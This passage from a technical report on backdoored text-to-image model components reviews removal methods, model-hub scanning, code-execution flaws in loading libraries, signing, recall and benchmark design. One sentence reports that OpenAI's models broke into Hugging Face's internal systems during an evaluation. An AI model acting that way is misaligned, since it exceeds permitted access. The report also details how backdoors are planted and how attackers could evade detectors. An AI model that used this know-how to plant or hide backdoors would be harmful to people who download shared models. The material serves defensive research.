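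A denoiser altered by EvilEdit, which edits cross-attention matrices directly, could be much easier to recognize. For a single trigger vector c, the edit adds a multiple of W(a − c)cᵀ to each matrix W, where a is the target's vector. This has the same form as one part of the decomposition used for adapters, with c as its input direction. A defender could subtract the original matrix to recover the trigger's direction without guessing any words, then look for phrases whose embeddings point the same way. The same direction should appear in every matrix the attacker edited.

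That calculation requires the exact matrix from before the edit. If the attacker first trained the denoiser to draw in a new style, subtracting the public base model would leave the style changes and the backdoor mixed together. The single direction might still stand out because it would recur across layers, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A BadT2I backdoor is even harder to isolate because the attack trains the whole denoiser and leaves no such simple pattern.

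### Removing a backdoor after one suspicious prompt

TNC-Detox, the removal method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, needs one prompt that a detector has flagged, the generation steps at which the model behaved abnormally, and a second model that generates normal images from the same prompt. The defender doesn't need to know which words are the trigger. The second model can contain other backdoors, and Wang and colleagues suggest checking it by looking at a few images it generates from the flagged prompt.

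A language model first writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, adding details but keeping the original words so that the trigger survives. The defender then generates pictures for each version with both models and trains the suspect model to reduce

‖ε̂(x_ref) − ε‖² + λ · cos(ε̂(x_ref), ε̂(x_bad))

Here x_ref is a noisy version of the reference model's picture, x_bad is a noisy version of the suspect model's picture, ε is the noise added to x_ref, and ε̂ is the suspect model's prediction. The first term trains the suspect model to produce the normal picture when it receives the suspicious prompt. The second term makes the model's predictions for the two pictures less alike, which disrupts the steps that lead to the attacker's target. Training covers only the generation steps where the anomalies occurred and takes about three minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

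These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here measures the distance from a clean reference model's pictures on ordinary prompts, so the values aren't comparable with those in earlier sections:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% | 0% | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.62 |
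| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| DreamBooth-style backdoor | 92.9% | 2% | 54.80 | 35.11 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.89 | 42.40 |

The backdoors almost disappeared, but the average FID understates the loss of image quality. FID worsened for three of the four attacks, by about 6 points on average. The overall average barely changed because the DreamBooth-style attack had damaged its model so badly that removing the backdoor greatly improved that model's FID.

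FID is also a poor measure of what a user of a customized model would lose. Pictures score better on FID when they resemble those of the reference model, which in these tests was Stable Diffusion 1.4. But someone who downloaded a denoiser for its anime style wants pictures that look different from Stable Diffusion 1.4's. Training on the reference model's pictures might weaken that style, and this can't be determined from a test on backdoored copies of the standard model.

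Both the second term and the choice of steps mattered. Without the second term, the average success rate after removal was 39.2 percent. With both terms but with training spread over all steps, it was 29.7 percent. Training on all steps for four times as long removed one of the BadT2I backdoors almost completely, but raised FID to 50.62, compared with 46.62 for the shorter, targeted training.

The method needs a flagged prompt to start from, so it can't clean a component that nobody has caught misbehaving. Wang and colleagues' own detector was only about 75 percent accurate on EvilEdit and the DreamBooth-style backdoor. A model may also contain several backdoors, and there is no obvious reason why training on variations of one prompt would remove the others.

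### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

Aravindan and colleagues remove a backdoor by using the suspect model as its own teacher. They assume that the model still draws a normal picture when the trigger is absent. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a prompt without the trigger, and another copy, the student, receives the same prompt with it. Training changes only the student's denoiser and reduces

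(1 − α) · L_pred + α · L_attn

L_pred is the mean squared difference between the two copies' noise predictions. L_attn is the mean squared difference between their cross-attention maps, and α sets the balance between the two losses. During training, the student gradually stops responding to the trigger.

The teacher has no attention map for the trigger because the trigger isn't in its prompt. Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, a black image and the map of an unrelated word. The black image trains the student to give the trigger no attention anywhere in the picture.

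*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed by some of the same researchers, that corrects pictures before they are finished. The method first generates pictures with and without the trigger and averages the denoiser's internal values for each group. The difference between the averages shows where the trigger has its effect. For a new picture, the method finds the regions that resemble this difference, replaces their values with ones from the prompt without the trigger, and smooths the edges.

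Both papers tested two BadT2I backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One adds a patch to a corner and the other turns the picture black and white. Quality is measured by CLIP-IQA, which rates how good a picture looks, and higher is better:

| Method | Patch: clean pictures after removal | Patch: quality | Style: clean pictures after removal | Style: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | No figure | 0.650 | No figure | 0.702 |
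| Erasing the trigger as a concept | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Further training on the original pictures | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Jha and colleagues | 100% | 0.702 | Partial, no figure | No figure |
| Aravindan and colleagues, predictions only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| Aravindan and colleagues, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| Aravindan and colleagues, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |

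The headline results in *Sealing The Backdoor*, 100 percent clean pictures for the patch and 93 percent for the style, come from different versions of the method. A defender has to choose one, and the version that uses the black image gives the best results overall. Matching the attention maps as well as the predictions adds little. On 100 test prompts, the black-image version produced one more clean picture for the patch and three more for the style than matching predictions alone, which could easily be chance. Using an unrelated word's map made the method much worse, with 45 percent clean pictures for the patch.

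Neither paper reports how often the backdoors worked before removal. This matters most for the black-and-white style backdoor, because Zhai and colleagues' own style backdoors worked at most about 76 percent of the time. If the black-and-white backdoor was no stronger, at least about 24 percent of triggered pictures would have been clean without any defence.

The quality scores rose after most of the removals, but this doesn't prove that the models were undamaged. A coloured patch makes a picture look worse, so removing the patch alone could raise the score. CLIP-IQA also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Separate FID and CLIP scores on prompts without the trigger would be better evidence.

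Jha and colleagues' method also requires values generated from the prompt without the trigger. A defender who can generate these can already produce a clean version of the picture, so deleting the trigger from the prompt would be simpler. As the paper describes it, the method leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor would remain in the component for the next person who downloads it.

#### When the trigger is an ordinary phrase

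All of these experiments used a trigger that could be deleted without changing the meaning of the prompt. If an attacker instead uses an everyday word as the trigger, deleting it also deletes part of the request. For example, if a model draws zebras for "dog", it can't learn what a dog looks like from its own outputs for prompts without the word "dog".

Wang and colleagues show that erasing a concept in such cases can severely damage the model. They used UCE, a method that edits the cross-attention matrices, to make an EvilEdit trigger (an adjective followed by "dog") equivalent to an empty prompt. The attack success rate fell from 46.8 to 0.6 percent, but FID on ordinary prompts, where lower is better, rose from 36.28 to 112.40. The empty prompt also left out the instruction to draw a dog. TNC-Detox did better because its reference pictures showed the correct subject.

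Knowing the trigger is therefore not always enough, and it is already a demanding requirement. A service that knows the trigger could block it or remove it from prompts. Retraining makes more sense when users need those words or someone wants to publish a clean version of the component. Aravindan and colleagues report that their method also works fairly well with only part of the trigger phrase, which would make it more useful when a detector has identified only some of the words.

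### Why an altered text encoder needs its own repair

The retraining methods above change the denoiser, which is the wrong place to repair a backdoored text encoder like the one in *Rickrolling the Artist*. That encoder turns a triggered prompt into the embeddings of the attacker's hidden prompt. Suppose the user asks for a lake and the hidden prompt asks for a cat. The denoiser then receives nearly the same input as it would from an ordinary cat prompt, so training it to draw a lake from that input would also spoil its response to ordinary cat prompts.

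A defender who knows the trigger could apply Aravindan and colleagues' idea to the encoder instead. Training would make the embeddings of a triggered prompt match those of the same prompt without the trigger, and a second loss term would keep the embeddings of ordinary prompts unchanged. *Rickrolling the Artist* uses almost the same objective to implant a backdoor, so there is good reason to expect it could remove one. The three removal papers don't test this, and Wang and colleagues' main experiments include no altered text encoder.

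In CBACT2I, by contrast, the mark isn't the embedding of anything a user would normally request, so retraining the denoiser to ignore it should remove the backdoor from that denoiser without degrading the images from other prompts. But the altered encoder would still produce the mark and could activate the backdoor in any other denoiser that had learned to respond to it.

### Wouldn't it be easier to replace the component?

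Replacing a suspect component with a trusted one is the simplest remedy, and often the best. It takes no training, and the user doesn't need to know the trigger. If a backdoor is divided between two components, replacing either one should stop the target from appearing.

The cost is whatever the component added. Wang and colleagues give this as the main reason for removing backdoors from a model instead of replacing it, since a company that switches to another model loses what made its service distinctive. The loss depends on the component:

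| Suspect component | Possible replacement | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The encoder that came with the base model | Support for another language or a special vocabulary |
| Denoiser | The base model's denoiser | A visual style or subject that the training added |
| LoRA adapter, loaded separately | None; the user unloads it | The adapter's subject or style |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the model | The model from before the merge | Everything merged since then, unless the user still has the separate files |
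| ControlNet | Another ControlNet for the same kind of control picture | Possibly some accuracy in following the layout |

A person with a few photographs of their own dog can train a new adapter on a clean base model, so they lose little by discarding a suspect one. A company whose denoiser took months of training on private pictures would lose much more. It would have good reason to try TNC-Detox, then check carefully whether the denoiser still produces the company's style.

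Replacement can also help locate a backdoor once someone has found a suspicious prompt. The user replaces the encoder, keeps everything else the same and runs the prompt again. They then restore the encoder and do the same with the denoiser. If the target disappears in only one of these tests, the component replaced in that test is probably responsible. If it disappears in both, the backdoor may be divided between the two components, or an altered encoder may be producing output that only the customized denoiser can turn into the target.

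A user who finds a backdoor split between the encoder and the denoiser should discard both. If they replaced only the encoder, the altered denoiser would respond again to any later encoder with the same mark.

All of this depends on having a trustworthy component. An original file from a well-known developer is a reasonable choice, although no test proves that it is clean. Another stranger's version of the same anime denoiser would give the user the desired style but might contain a different backdoor.

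### Would removal also strip protective backdoors?

A removal tool can't distinguish a backdoor that harms people from one that protects them. PersGuard uses a backdoor to stop people from customizing a model with protected photographs, THEMIS uses one to prevent misuse of a learned word, and some watermarks use a secret trigger to identify a model's owner. The training objective in *Sealing The Backdoor* makes a model behave as though the trigger were absent, whatever the trigger was for. Someone could try the same procedure to remove a protection.

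A company could also remove a protection by accident. Suppose a publisher makes its model draw an empty room whenever a prompt combines a celebrity's name with words that suggest misuse. A detector might flag one of these prompts because the picture suddenly departs from the prompt. If the company then used TNC-Detox with an unprotected reference model, the method would train the model to draw what the publisher had blocked. The main tests of the three removal methods involve only attacks, so they don't show how often this would happen or how well protective backdoors would resist removal.

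Publishers could reduce accidents by saying that a component contains a protection and describing what it does. A company that recognized the empty room from the description would know to leave that behaviour alone. But an attacker could describe a malicious backdoor as a protection, so the company would still need to test whether the output is as harmless as the publisher claims.

The damage from removing a protection also depends on whether an unprotected alternative is available. A removal tool adds little for a person determined to misuse a protected base model, because they can usually download an unprotected one. But if a protected file contains a learned word that depicts a private person, it may be the only public source of that person's likeness, and removing its protection could make possible the pictures that the publisher meant to prevent.

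## What can sharing platforms and developers do?

Replacing a suspect component helps only if the replacement is trustworthy, and the safeguards that sharing sites and developers now use can't establish that. They can show that a file contains no known malware, that nobody has altered it since its release, or which account released it. A file can pass all these checks and still have a backdoor in its weights. Knowing the publisher does narrow down who could have placed the backdoor and make it easier to withdraw the files involved.

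### What do the sharing sites scan for?

Most scanning looks for program code, largely because of a file format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data in the programming language Python. These instructions can import and run functions, so loading a malicious file can start a program without the user's knowledge. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site's scanner reads the instructions without running them, lists the functions each file imports, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that the scan isn't foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user.

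According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone changes a repository. ClamAV used to miss pickle exploits, but its developer, Cisco, has since announced an update for threats specific to AI models. Scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also look for harmful code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points out that code inside a model file isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner is designed to limit false alarms.

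These scanners can miss the malicious files they are built to detect. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a malicious pickle file that the security company Trail of Bits uploaded to a test repository on Hugging Face, where the site's scanners didn't detect it. When someone loaded the file, it could fetch a different model from the internet and run that instead. An attacker could deliver a backdoored model this way, and screening the weights stored in the file would miss the backdoor because the user never runs those weights.

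Civitai's checks are similar. Its *Model versions* lists two scan results for each file, one for pickle code and one for viruses. Neither site's documentation describes testing the pictures a component produces. The sites might run tests they don't publish, but Civitai accepted the poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues uploaded.

A site can remove the pickle problem by refusing the format. Safetensors, the usual alternative, stores the weights as plain numbers and contains no instructions to run. Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for image models, blocks pickle files and anything else that hasn't passed its checks. Its *Model Safety & Download Verification* (2026) reports that all 16,064 of its downloadable files had passed. No outside auditor has confirmed that figure. An adapter with the MasqLoRA backdoor could also pass these checks.

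### When the loading software runs code anyway

A safe format protects only the weights, and a downloaded model usually comes with other files. On Hugging Face, the repository for a complete image generator contains a configuration file that lists the components to assemble, and can also contain custom code. People install Hugging Face's diffusers library, which loads and runs image generators, about seven million times a month. The library should run a repository's custom code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code.

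In 2026, security researchers reported five ways around that setting. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced all five to one mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step. Any code that only the later step detected ran without permission.

An attacker could exploit one of the flaws just by giving a program file a name that the later step recognized but the check did not. The model still worked normally afterwards, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

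Another flaw depended on timing. The library requested the configuration file about 0.3 seconds before the rest of the model, and an attacker could change the repository in between. Catching one particular person this way would be nearly impossible, but catching any one user of a popular repository would be much easier. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, an average of about 0.035 of them are between the two requests at any moment, so an attacker would need about 29 brief changes, on average, to catch one. Pinning the model to one exact version would have protected a user from this flaw, because both requests would have fetched the same version.

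OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes one of the remaining three flaws. The check was part of the download function, so the library skipped it when someone loaded a model from their own disk. A careful user could have downloaded a model, scanned its weights, loaded the saved copy and still run hidden code.

Hugging Face fixed all five flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. Older versions remain vulnerable. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. In May, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026), the public record of the file-name flaw, rated its exploitation as proof-of-concept, one level below active attacks.

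Hugging Face's transformers library, which loads the text encoders for many image generators, had similar problems. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let an attacker run code by altering a single field in a configuration file. It affected computers with a certain optional package installed and lasted about six months, until the release of version 5.3.0 in March 2026. Another flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), let a repository override the user's refusal to run remote code.

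Safetensors couldn't have prevented any of this, because the harmful code was outside the weight files. Such code could also install a backdoor by changing the weights in memory after all scans had finished. But the diffusers flaws were in the function that loads a whole generator. Someone who adds a safetensors adapter to a generator they already have loads the adapter with a different function, so the main risk from the adapter is a backdoor in its weights.

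### What do hashes and signatures prove?

A matching hash shows that two files are identical. Civitai computes six kinds of hash for its files, and a user can hash a downloaded file and look up the result on the site. This check detects damaged downloads and altered copies from elsewhere. It does not detect a backdoor added by the original uploader, because Civitai computes the hash from the file that already contains it.

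A hash on the same site as the file also gives little protection if someone breaks into the site, since the intruder could change both. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during an evaluation in July 2026, although Zaban and Shani report that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models.

A digital signature makes such a change harder to hide. The publisher uses a private key to sign the hashes of the model's files, and the user's software checks the signature against the publisher's identity. An intruder who changed the files would need that key to produce a valid new signature. They could still delete the signature, and a user who wasn't expecting one might not notice.

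Model signing is a recent practice. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The software works with any model format, so a publisher could sign a small adapter as well as a complete generator. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two model collections, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have adopted the signing format. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with a personal key.

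How much a signature proves about the publisher depends on the key. OpenSSF's software accepts certificates that publishers make for themselves. An anonymous attacker can make one in minutes, so such a signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed the file. The software also supports Sigstore, which ties a signature to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a user checking a model against the publisher's claimed identity and the login service behind it.

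Hugging Face says that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety, but that a user who knows and trusts the signer can be fairly confident the file is safe. This advice is reasonable for malware, which a careful publisher would probably avoid including, but weaker for backdoors, because an honest hobbyist could merge in a stranger's poisoned adapter and sign the result without knowing about the backdoor.

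### How could a site recall a backdoored component?

To find out which models contain a poisoned adapter, people need a record of each model's components, which software developers call a bill of materials. For an assembled image generator, it would name the base model, text encoder, denoiser, adapters and ControlNets, with the source, version and hash of each. A merged adapter would need its own list of the adapters that went into it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this general kind.

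A signed list of components can still be inaccurate. An attacker would leave the backdoor off the list, and a hobbyist might not know what an adapter contained before merging it. The list becomes valuable once somebody discovers a bad component, because everyone who recorded that component can check within minutes which of their models contain it.

Civitai has some of the features a recall would need. It can archive a model, which withdraws its files, or mark it as taken down. A program can also send the hashes of up to 100 local files at once and get back the record of each file Civitai recognizes, including any such mark. But if the publisher or the site has unpublished a version, the reply is the same as for a file Civitai never hosted, so a user can't tell from it whether there is a problem.

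Copies already on people's computers are the bigger problem. Civitai's documentation uses the example of one version of a model with 215,627 downloads. If a model that popular turned out to have a backdoor, removing it from the site would protect new users but leave existing copies in place. A public list of hashes of recalled files, with the reason for each recall, would help people who already have those files. It would catch only exact copies, though, because merging an adapter or saving it at lower precision changes the hash but may not remove the backdoor.

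Recall also works less well against a backdoor split between two components. An attacker could publish the text encoder and the denoiser from separate accounts, so removing everything from one account would leave the other component available.

### What does guidance ask for, and who has to follow it?

The signing specification from OpenSSF and the guidance from CoSAI are voluntary. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for people who want to use downloaded models with university data or systems, is also voluntary for anyone outside the university. Binding terms, such as a component's licence and a developer's contracts with customers, cover matters like commercial use and attribution. The checklist includes checking these terms, but complying with a licence doesn't make the weights any safer.

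Oxford's checklist ends with three questions, and approval should stop if the answer to any of them is "no". The first is whether the developer can trace where a model came from and what its makers trained it on. Most shared adapters would fail, since only about a fifth of those that Africa and colleagues collected came with a detailed training record.

The second question is whether the model has behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The checklist recommends two public resources for test ideas: a list by the software security group OWASP of the ten main security risks in language model applications, and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Most of the tests it names itself are for language models, such as tests for hallucination and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model. Its tests for bias and unsafe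 output also suit an image generator, but they would reveal a backdoor only if a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

The third question is whether the model has a named owner, a recorded version and a date for its next review. This is the easiest requirement for a small developer to meet, and a recall depends on it.

### What can a small developer do now?

These steps run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the costs are estimates:

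| Step | Cost | What it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update diffusers to 0.38.0 or later, and keep transformers current | Minutes | Known flaws that run hidden code | Backdoors in weights |
| Choose safetensors files | Minutes | Malware in weight files | Backdoors in weights |
| Record each component's source, version and hash, and pin the version | Minutes per component | Later changes by the publisher or an intruder | A backdoor present from the start |
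| Check the publisher's history and any signature | Up to an hour | Impersonation and altered copies | A malicious or deceived publisher |
| Run the model first on an isolated system without passwords or private data | An hour or two | Malware that scanners missed | Backdoors in weights |
| Test the assembled model on real prompts, with and without each new component | Hours of computing, plus inspection | Backdoors with common triggers, including divided ones | Rare triggers |
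| Monitor prompts with a detector | Continuing | Some triggers that testing missed | Many subtle targets, such as a change of style |

The first five steps are ordinary computer security, and developers should take them even though they do almost nothing about a backdoor that was there from the start. Pinning offers some protection if a publisher builds an audience with a clean adapter and then adds a backdoor in an update, because a developer who has pinned the earlier version won't receive the update automatically. Developers should test an update as they would a new component, and keep the old version so they can return to it.

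Testing on real prompts takes more effort than most people give it. If the trigger occurs in one in 1,000 prompts, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. At five seconds per picture, generating a picture for each prompt with and without the new component takes a little over eight hours. The developer then has to notice the few pairs, perhaps only one, where the component changed something it shouldn't have. Using the same starting noise for both pictures makes this easier, especially with an adapter that is supposed to change only the style.

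For a simple style or subject, training an adapter can take less work than testing one published by a stranger. The training can take only minutes, and most of the work is in collecting and captioning the pictures. A developer who does this no longer has to trust the publisher of a downloaded adapter. However, the new adapter still depends on a base model that might have a backdoor, and a developer who takes the training pictures from a public collection also has to trust whoever put it together.

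## What research does a component-level view call for?

Few of the steps a developer can take today address a backdoor in a component's weights, and the researchers who built the attacks say better defences are needed. Jiang and colleagues, whose CBACT2I attack divides a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoiser, call for countermeasures but don't design one. Lyu and colleagues, who built MasqLoRA, want sharing communities to audit adapters. They argue that prompt-level detectors can't do this, because an auditor would have to run an enormous number of prompts through every adapter.

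To be useful, a study of a defence needs a result that would show the defence doesn't work. Only one of these five proposals comes directly from an attack paper:

| Study | Where the idea comes from | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit adapters for phrases whose meaning they change | Lyu and colleagues | Honest adapters raise alarms about as often as backdoored ones |
| Test components in pairs | Inferred from CBACT2I, with a method from software testing | Testers find no more planted backdoors than they would by spending the same computing time on separate checks |
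| Check the embeddings that an encoder sends to the denoiser | Inferred from how CBACT2I works | An attacker who knows about the check evades it and still succeeds |
| Build a benchmark for backdoors in components | Inferred from gaps in existing tests | It ranks defences in the same order as existing tests |
| Survey the weights of published adapters | Inferred; Africa and colleagues surveyed training records | The screening misses most backdoors planted in the sample |

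### How many combinations would someone have to test?

Suppose a platform offers 20 text encoders, 50 denoisers and 200 adapters that work in any combination. Checking each component separately takes 270 tests. But choosing one of each gives 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 possible models, and a backdoor divided among components might work in only a few of them.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. One of their methods is pairwise testing, in which they choose test runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For the platform, this takes 10,000 assembled models. That is the minimum, because each model contains only one of the 50 × 200 = 10,000 pairs of a denoiser and an adapter.

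It doesn't need more either. Number the components from zero, and give the model with denoiser d and adapter a the encoder whose number is

(d + a) mod 20

which is the remainder when d + a is divided by 20. As the adapter changes, each denoiser meets all 20 encoders, and as the denoiser changes, so does each adapter. A tester who is worried only about CBACT2I can leave out the adapters and test the 1,000 pairs of an encoder and a denoiser.

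With 100 prompts per model and five seconds per picture, checking each component separately would take about 38 hours on one graphics processor. Pairwise testing would take 58 days, and testing every combination would take more than three years. A platform could spend 58 days on pairwise tests of its most popular components, but it could not test everything it hosts this way. With 200,000 adapters instead of 200, it would have to test ten million models.

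Pairwise testing will probably miss a backdoor split across three components. It tests only 10,000 of the 200,000 possible models, so a particular set of three has a 5 percent chance of being tested.

Testing also misses any backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test prompts. If the trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 prompts, 100 prompts have about a 10 percent chance of including it. The tester can raise this chance for some pairs of components without running more prompts. Each encoder-denoiser pair occurs in ten of the 10,000 models, so using different prompts for each model tests the pair on 1,000 prompts and raises the chance to 63 percent. Each denoiser-adapter pair occurs in only one model, so its chance stays at about 10 percent.

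If users load two adapters at once, there are 19,900 further pairs to test. A tester could load four adapters at a time, which covers six pairs per model, so a few thousand models could be enough. But the adapters may weaken one another's backdoors, as they did when Lyu and colleagues stacked their style adapters.

A blind trial could show whether pairwise testing is worth the effort. One team would plant altered components in a collection of unaltered ones, and another would search for them without knowing how many there were. Some of the planted backdoors should be contained in a single component, since checking each component on its own might find those with less effort.

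### Checking what the encoder sends

In CBACT2I, the altered encoder marks the text embeddings whenever the prompt contains the trigger, and the altered denoiser responds to the mark. A program could inspect the embeddings at that handover. It would run each prompt through both the downloaded encoder Ẽ and a trusted reference encoder E, then compute the distance

dᵢ = ‖Ẽ(y)ᵢ − E(y)ᵢ‖

for each of the 77 vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses for a prompt y. It would raise an alarm if any dᵢ was far outside the range for ordinary prompts. This adds one run of the text encoder, which takes little time compared with the dozens of denoising steps that follow.

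The program compares vectors separately because an overall score can hide one unusual vector. A benign encoder with a new vocabulary might easily change the embeddings more than CBACT2I does, and then no threshold on the overall score would separate the two.

The published version of CBACT2I would be easy to recognize even without a reference encoder because its mark, unlike ordinary vectors, has the same number in every entry. But an attacker could choose a different mark in minutes, so a check designed around this one would catch only copies of the attack that reuse it.

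A more careful attacker might make the mark resemble an ordinary vector, but unaltered encoders might then produce something close to the mark by accident. The target would appear for people who had only the altered denoiser, and the backdoor would no longer be dormant. The size of this risk to the attacker depends on how much space there is between the vectors that unaltered encoders produce, which only an experiment can measure.

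The attacker could also spread the mark over many vectors. The start token's vector can't vary with the prompt, which leaves 76. If the attacker divides a total change of size D equally among them, each moves by D/√76, or about a ninth of D. A check of only the largest change would probably miss this, so the program should also look for small changes that point the same way across prompts.

To test the check fairly, researchers should act as this attacker. They would add a penalty for triggering the check to the encoder's training objective, increase it in stages, and record the attack success rate and the detection rate at each stage. If the attack still succeeds 90 percent of the time when the check detects almost nothing, the check is useless against attackers who know about it. But the check forces attackers to weaken the backdoor in order to hide it if the success rate drops sharply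 as the detection rate approaches zero.

Even a good handover check would cover only some attacks. BadT2I and EvilEdit put the whole backdoor in the denoiser, so the embeddings it receives are normal. Checking an encoder for another language also requires a reference encoder that understands that language, since OpenAI's original would produce poor embeddings for most of the prompts. Because some adapters change the text encoder, the check should run after the user has loaded all adapters.

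Models with several text encoders need a separate check for each encoder. To attack SDXL, which has two, Lyu and colleagues computed a similarity score for each encoder and averaged them. A defender should keep the scores separate, because averaging them can make a large change in one encoder look like a moderate change in both. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.6 average to 0.8.

### What do existing benchmarks cover?

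Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe *BackdoorDM* as the first comprehensive benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models. It contains nine attacks and four defences. The attack targets are a fixed image, a patch, a replaced object, a changed style and an added object. Lin and colleagues introduced the added-object target by adapting earlier attacks, for example so that a prompt for a dog produced a dog and a zebra.

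The benchmark's most useful contribution is a score for how much of the user's request still appears in the image. GPT-4o lists the objects and details in the prompt that are unrelated to the target, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and answers the questions from the image. The score is the share of those details that are present. GPT-4o also checks whether the target appeared, as does an ordinary image classifier for some attacks.

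These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the trigger was supposed to replace a dog with a cat:

| Attack | Target appeared, GPT-4o | Target appeared, classifier | Rest of the prompt survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist*, whole prompt | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% |
| New-token backdoor | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% |
| DreamBooth-style backdoor | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% |
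| BadT2I, object version | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% |

The two attacks that succeeded most often also destroyed most of the rest of the picture, which a user would notice. EvilEdit and BadT2I kept the rest of the picture mostly intact but often failed to produce the target cat. Ranking attacks by success rate alone would therefore put the most conspicuous ones first.

A common benchmark also corrects some overly favourable results. The original EvilEdit paper reported a 100 percent success rate on one short prompt, but the attack's rate on the benchmark was 61.1 percent. The measured rate still depends on the judge, since the classifier's figure for EvilEdit is 24 points lower than GPT-4o's. Another attack, BiBadDiff, put its patch in only 34 percent of pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest it did badly because they used realistic prompts instead of the simple template in its original test.

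GPT-4o's questions could help judge the million pictures that pairwise testing would produce, but they would miss some backdoors. BadT2I's style version turned 91.3 percent of triggered pictures black and white while preserving 90.7 percent of the remaining details. Checking only whether these pictures contained what the prompt described would reveal almost nothing wrong. Comparing each picture with one from a trusted model would be more likely to reveal the change.

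None of the benchmark's nine attacks is split between components or hidden in a LoRA adapter, so it can't show whether a defence works on a component that behaves normally on its own, or on an adapter that also has a legitimate function. Lin and colleagues plan to extend the benchmark to speech and video, but that wouldn't fill these gaps.

### What would a fair test include?

A benchmark for components would need six things that existing tests provide only in part:

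| Requirement | Closest existing test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and altered components in every pairing | Jiang and colleagues compared four pairings | What the trigger does when only the encoder is altered |
| Subtle targets | Lin and colleagues included styles and objects | Whether defences notice advertising and bias |
| Harmless customized components | Lyu and colleagues compared their adapter with a benign one | How often defences flag a wide range of honest components |
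| Realistic trigger rates | Jiang and colleagues put triggers in 60 of 3,000 prompts | How newer detectors perform when triggers are rare |
| Attackers who know the defence | None of these tests | How much each defence loses against them |
| Transformer models with several text encoders | NDDL's test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Attacks other than *Rickrolling the Artist* |

#### Pairings and controls

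Tests of an encoder and a denoiser should include three versions of each: the original, an honestly customized one and a backdoored one. Researchers should run all nine pairings with and without the trigger. The honestly customized versions are important because a detector might simply respond to customization, flagging an ordinary anime denoiser as often as a backdoored one.

Testing whether a backdoor is dormant requires more than a few sample pictures. If 300 triggered prompts never produce the target, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. They should also check whether the trigger changes the picture in other ways, by generating each picture from the same starting noise with both the altered encoder and a clean one. Comparing pictures from two clean encoders would show how much variation is normal.

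Each text encoder can be clean or altered, and so can the denoiser, so a model with three encoders has 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Testing some of these would show whether, in CBACT2I, a single altered encoder can activate the altered denoiser while the other two encoders behave normally.

#### Trigger rates

If researchers report the share of triggered prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged separately, anyone can calculate a detector's precision for any trigger rate. A fair test therefore doesn't have to use a realistic mixture of prompts, but it should include many harmless ones. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* uses 1,000 for each attack. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300 in every 100,000 harmless prompts.

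#### Attackers who adapt

The mathematics behind a detector often shows how to attack it. Li and colleagues prove that when SET scales the attention scores by a factor λ close to one, the average change in the output is approximately

Γ · (λ − 1)²

The argument holds only if Γ differs between harmless and triggered prompts, so an attacker could penalize that difference when training a backdoor. SET might still detect the backdoor at values of λ far from one.

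Li and colleagues say in their introduction that SET outperforms other detectors in adaptive settings, but the five attacks in their experiments all predate SET, and none was designed to evade it. Researchers should test each new detector against at least one attack designed specifically to evade it, preferably by people who didn't build the detector and have no stake in its success.

### Surveying what people have published

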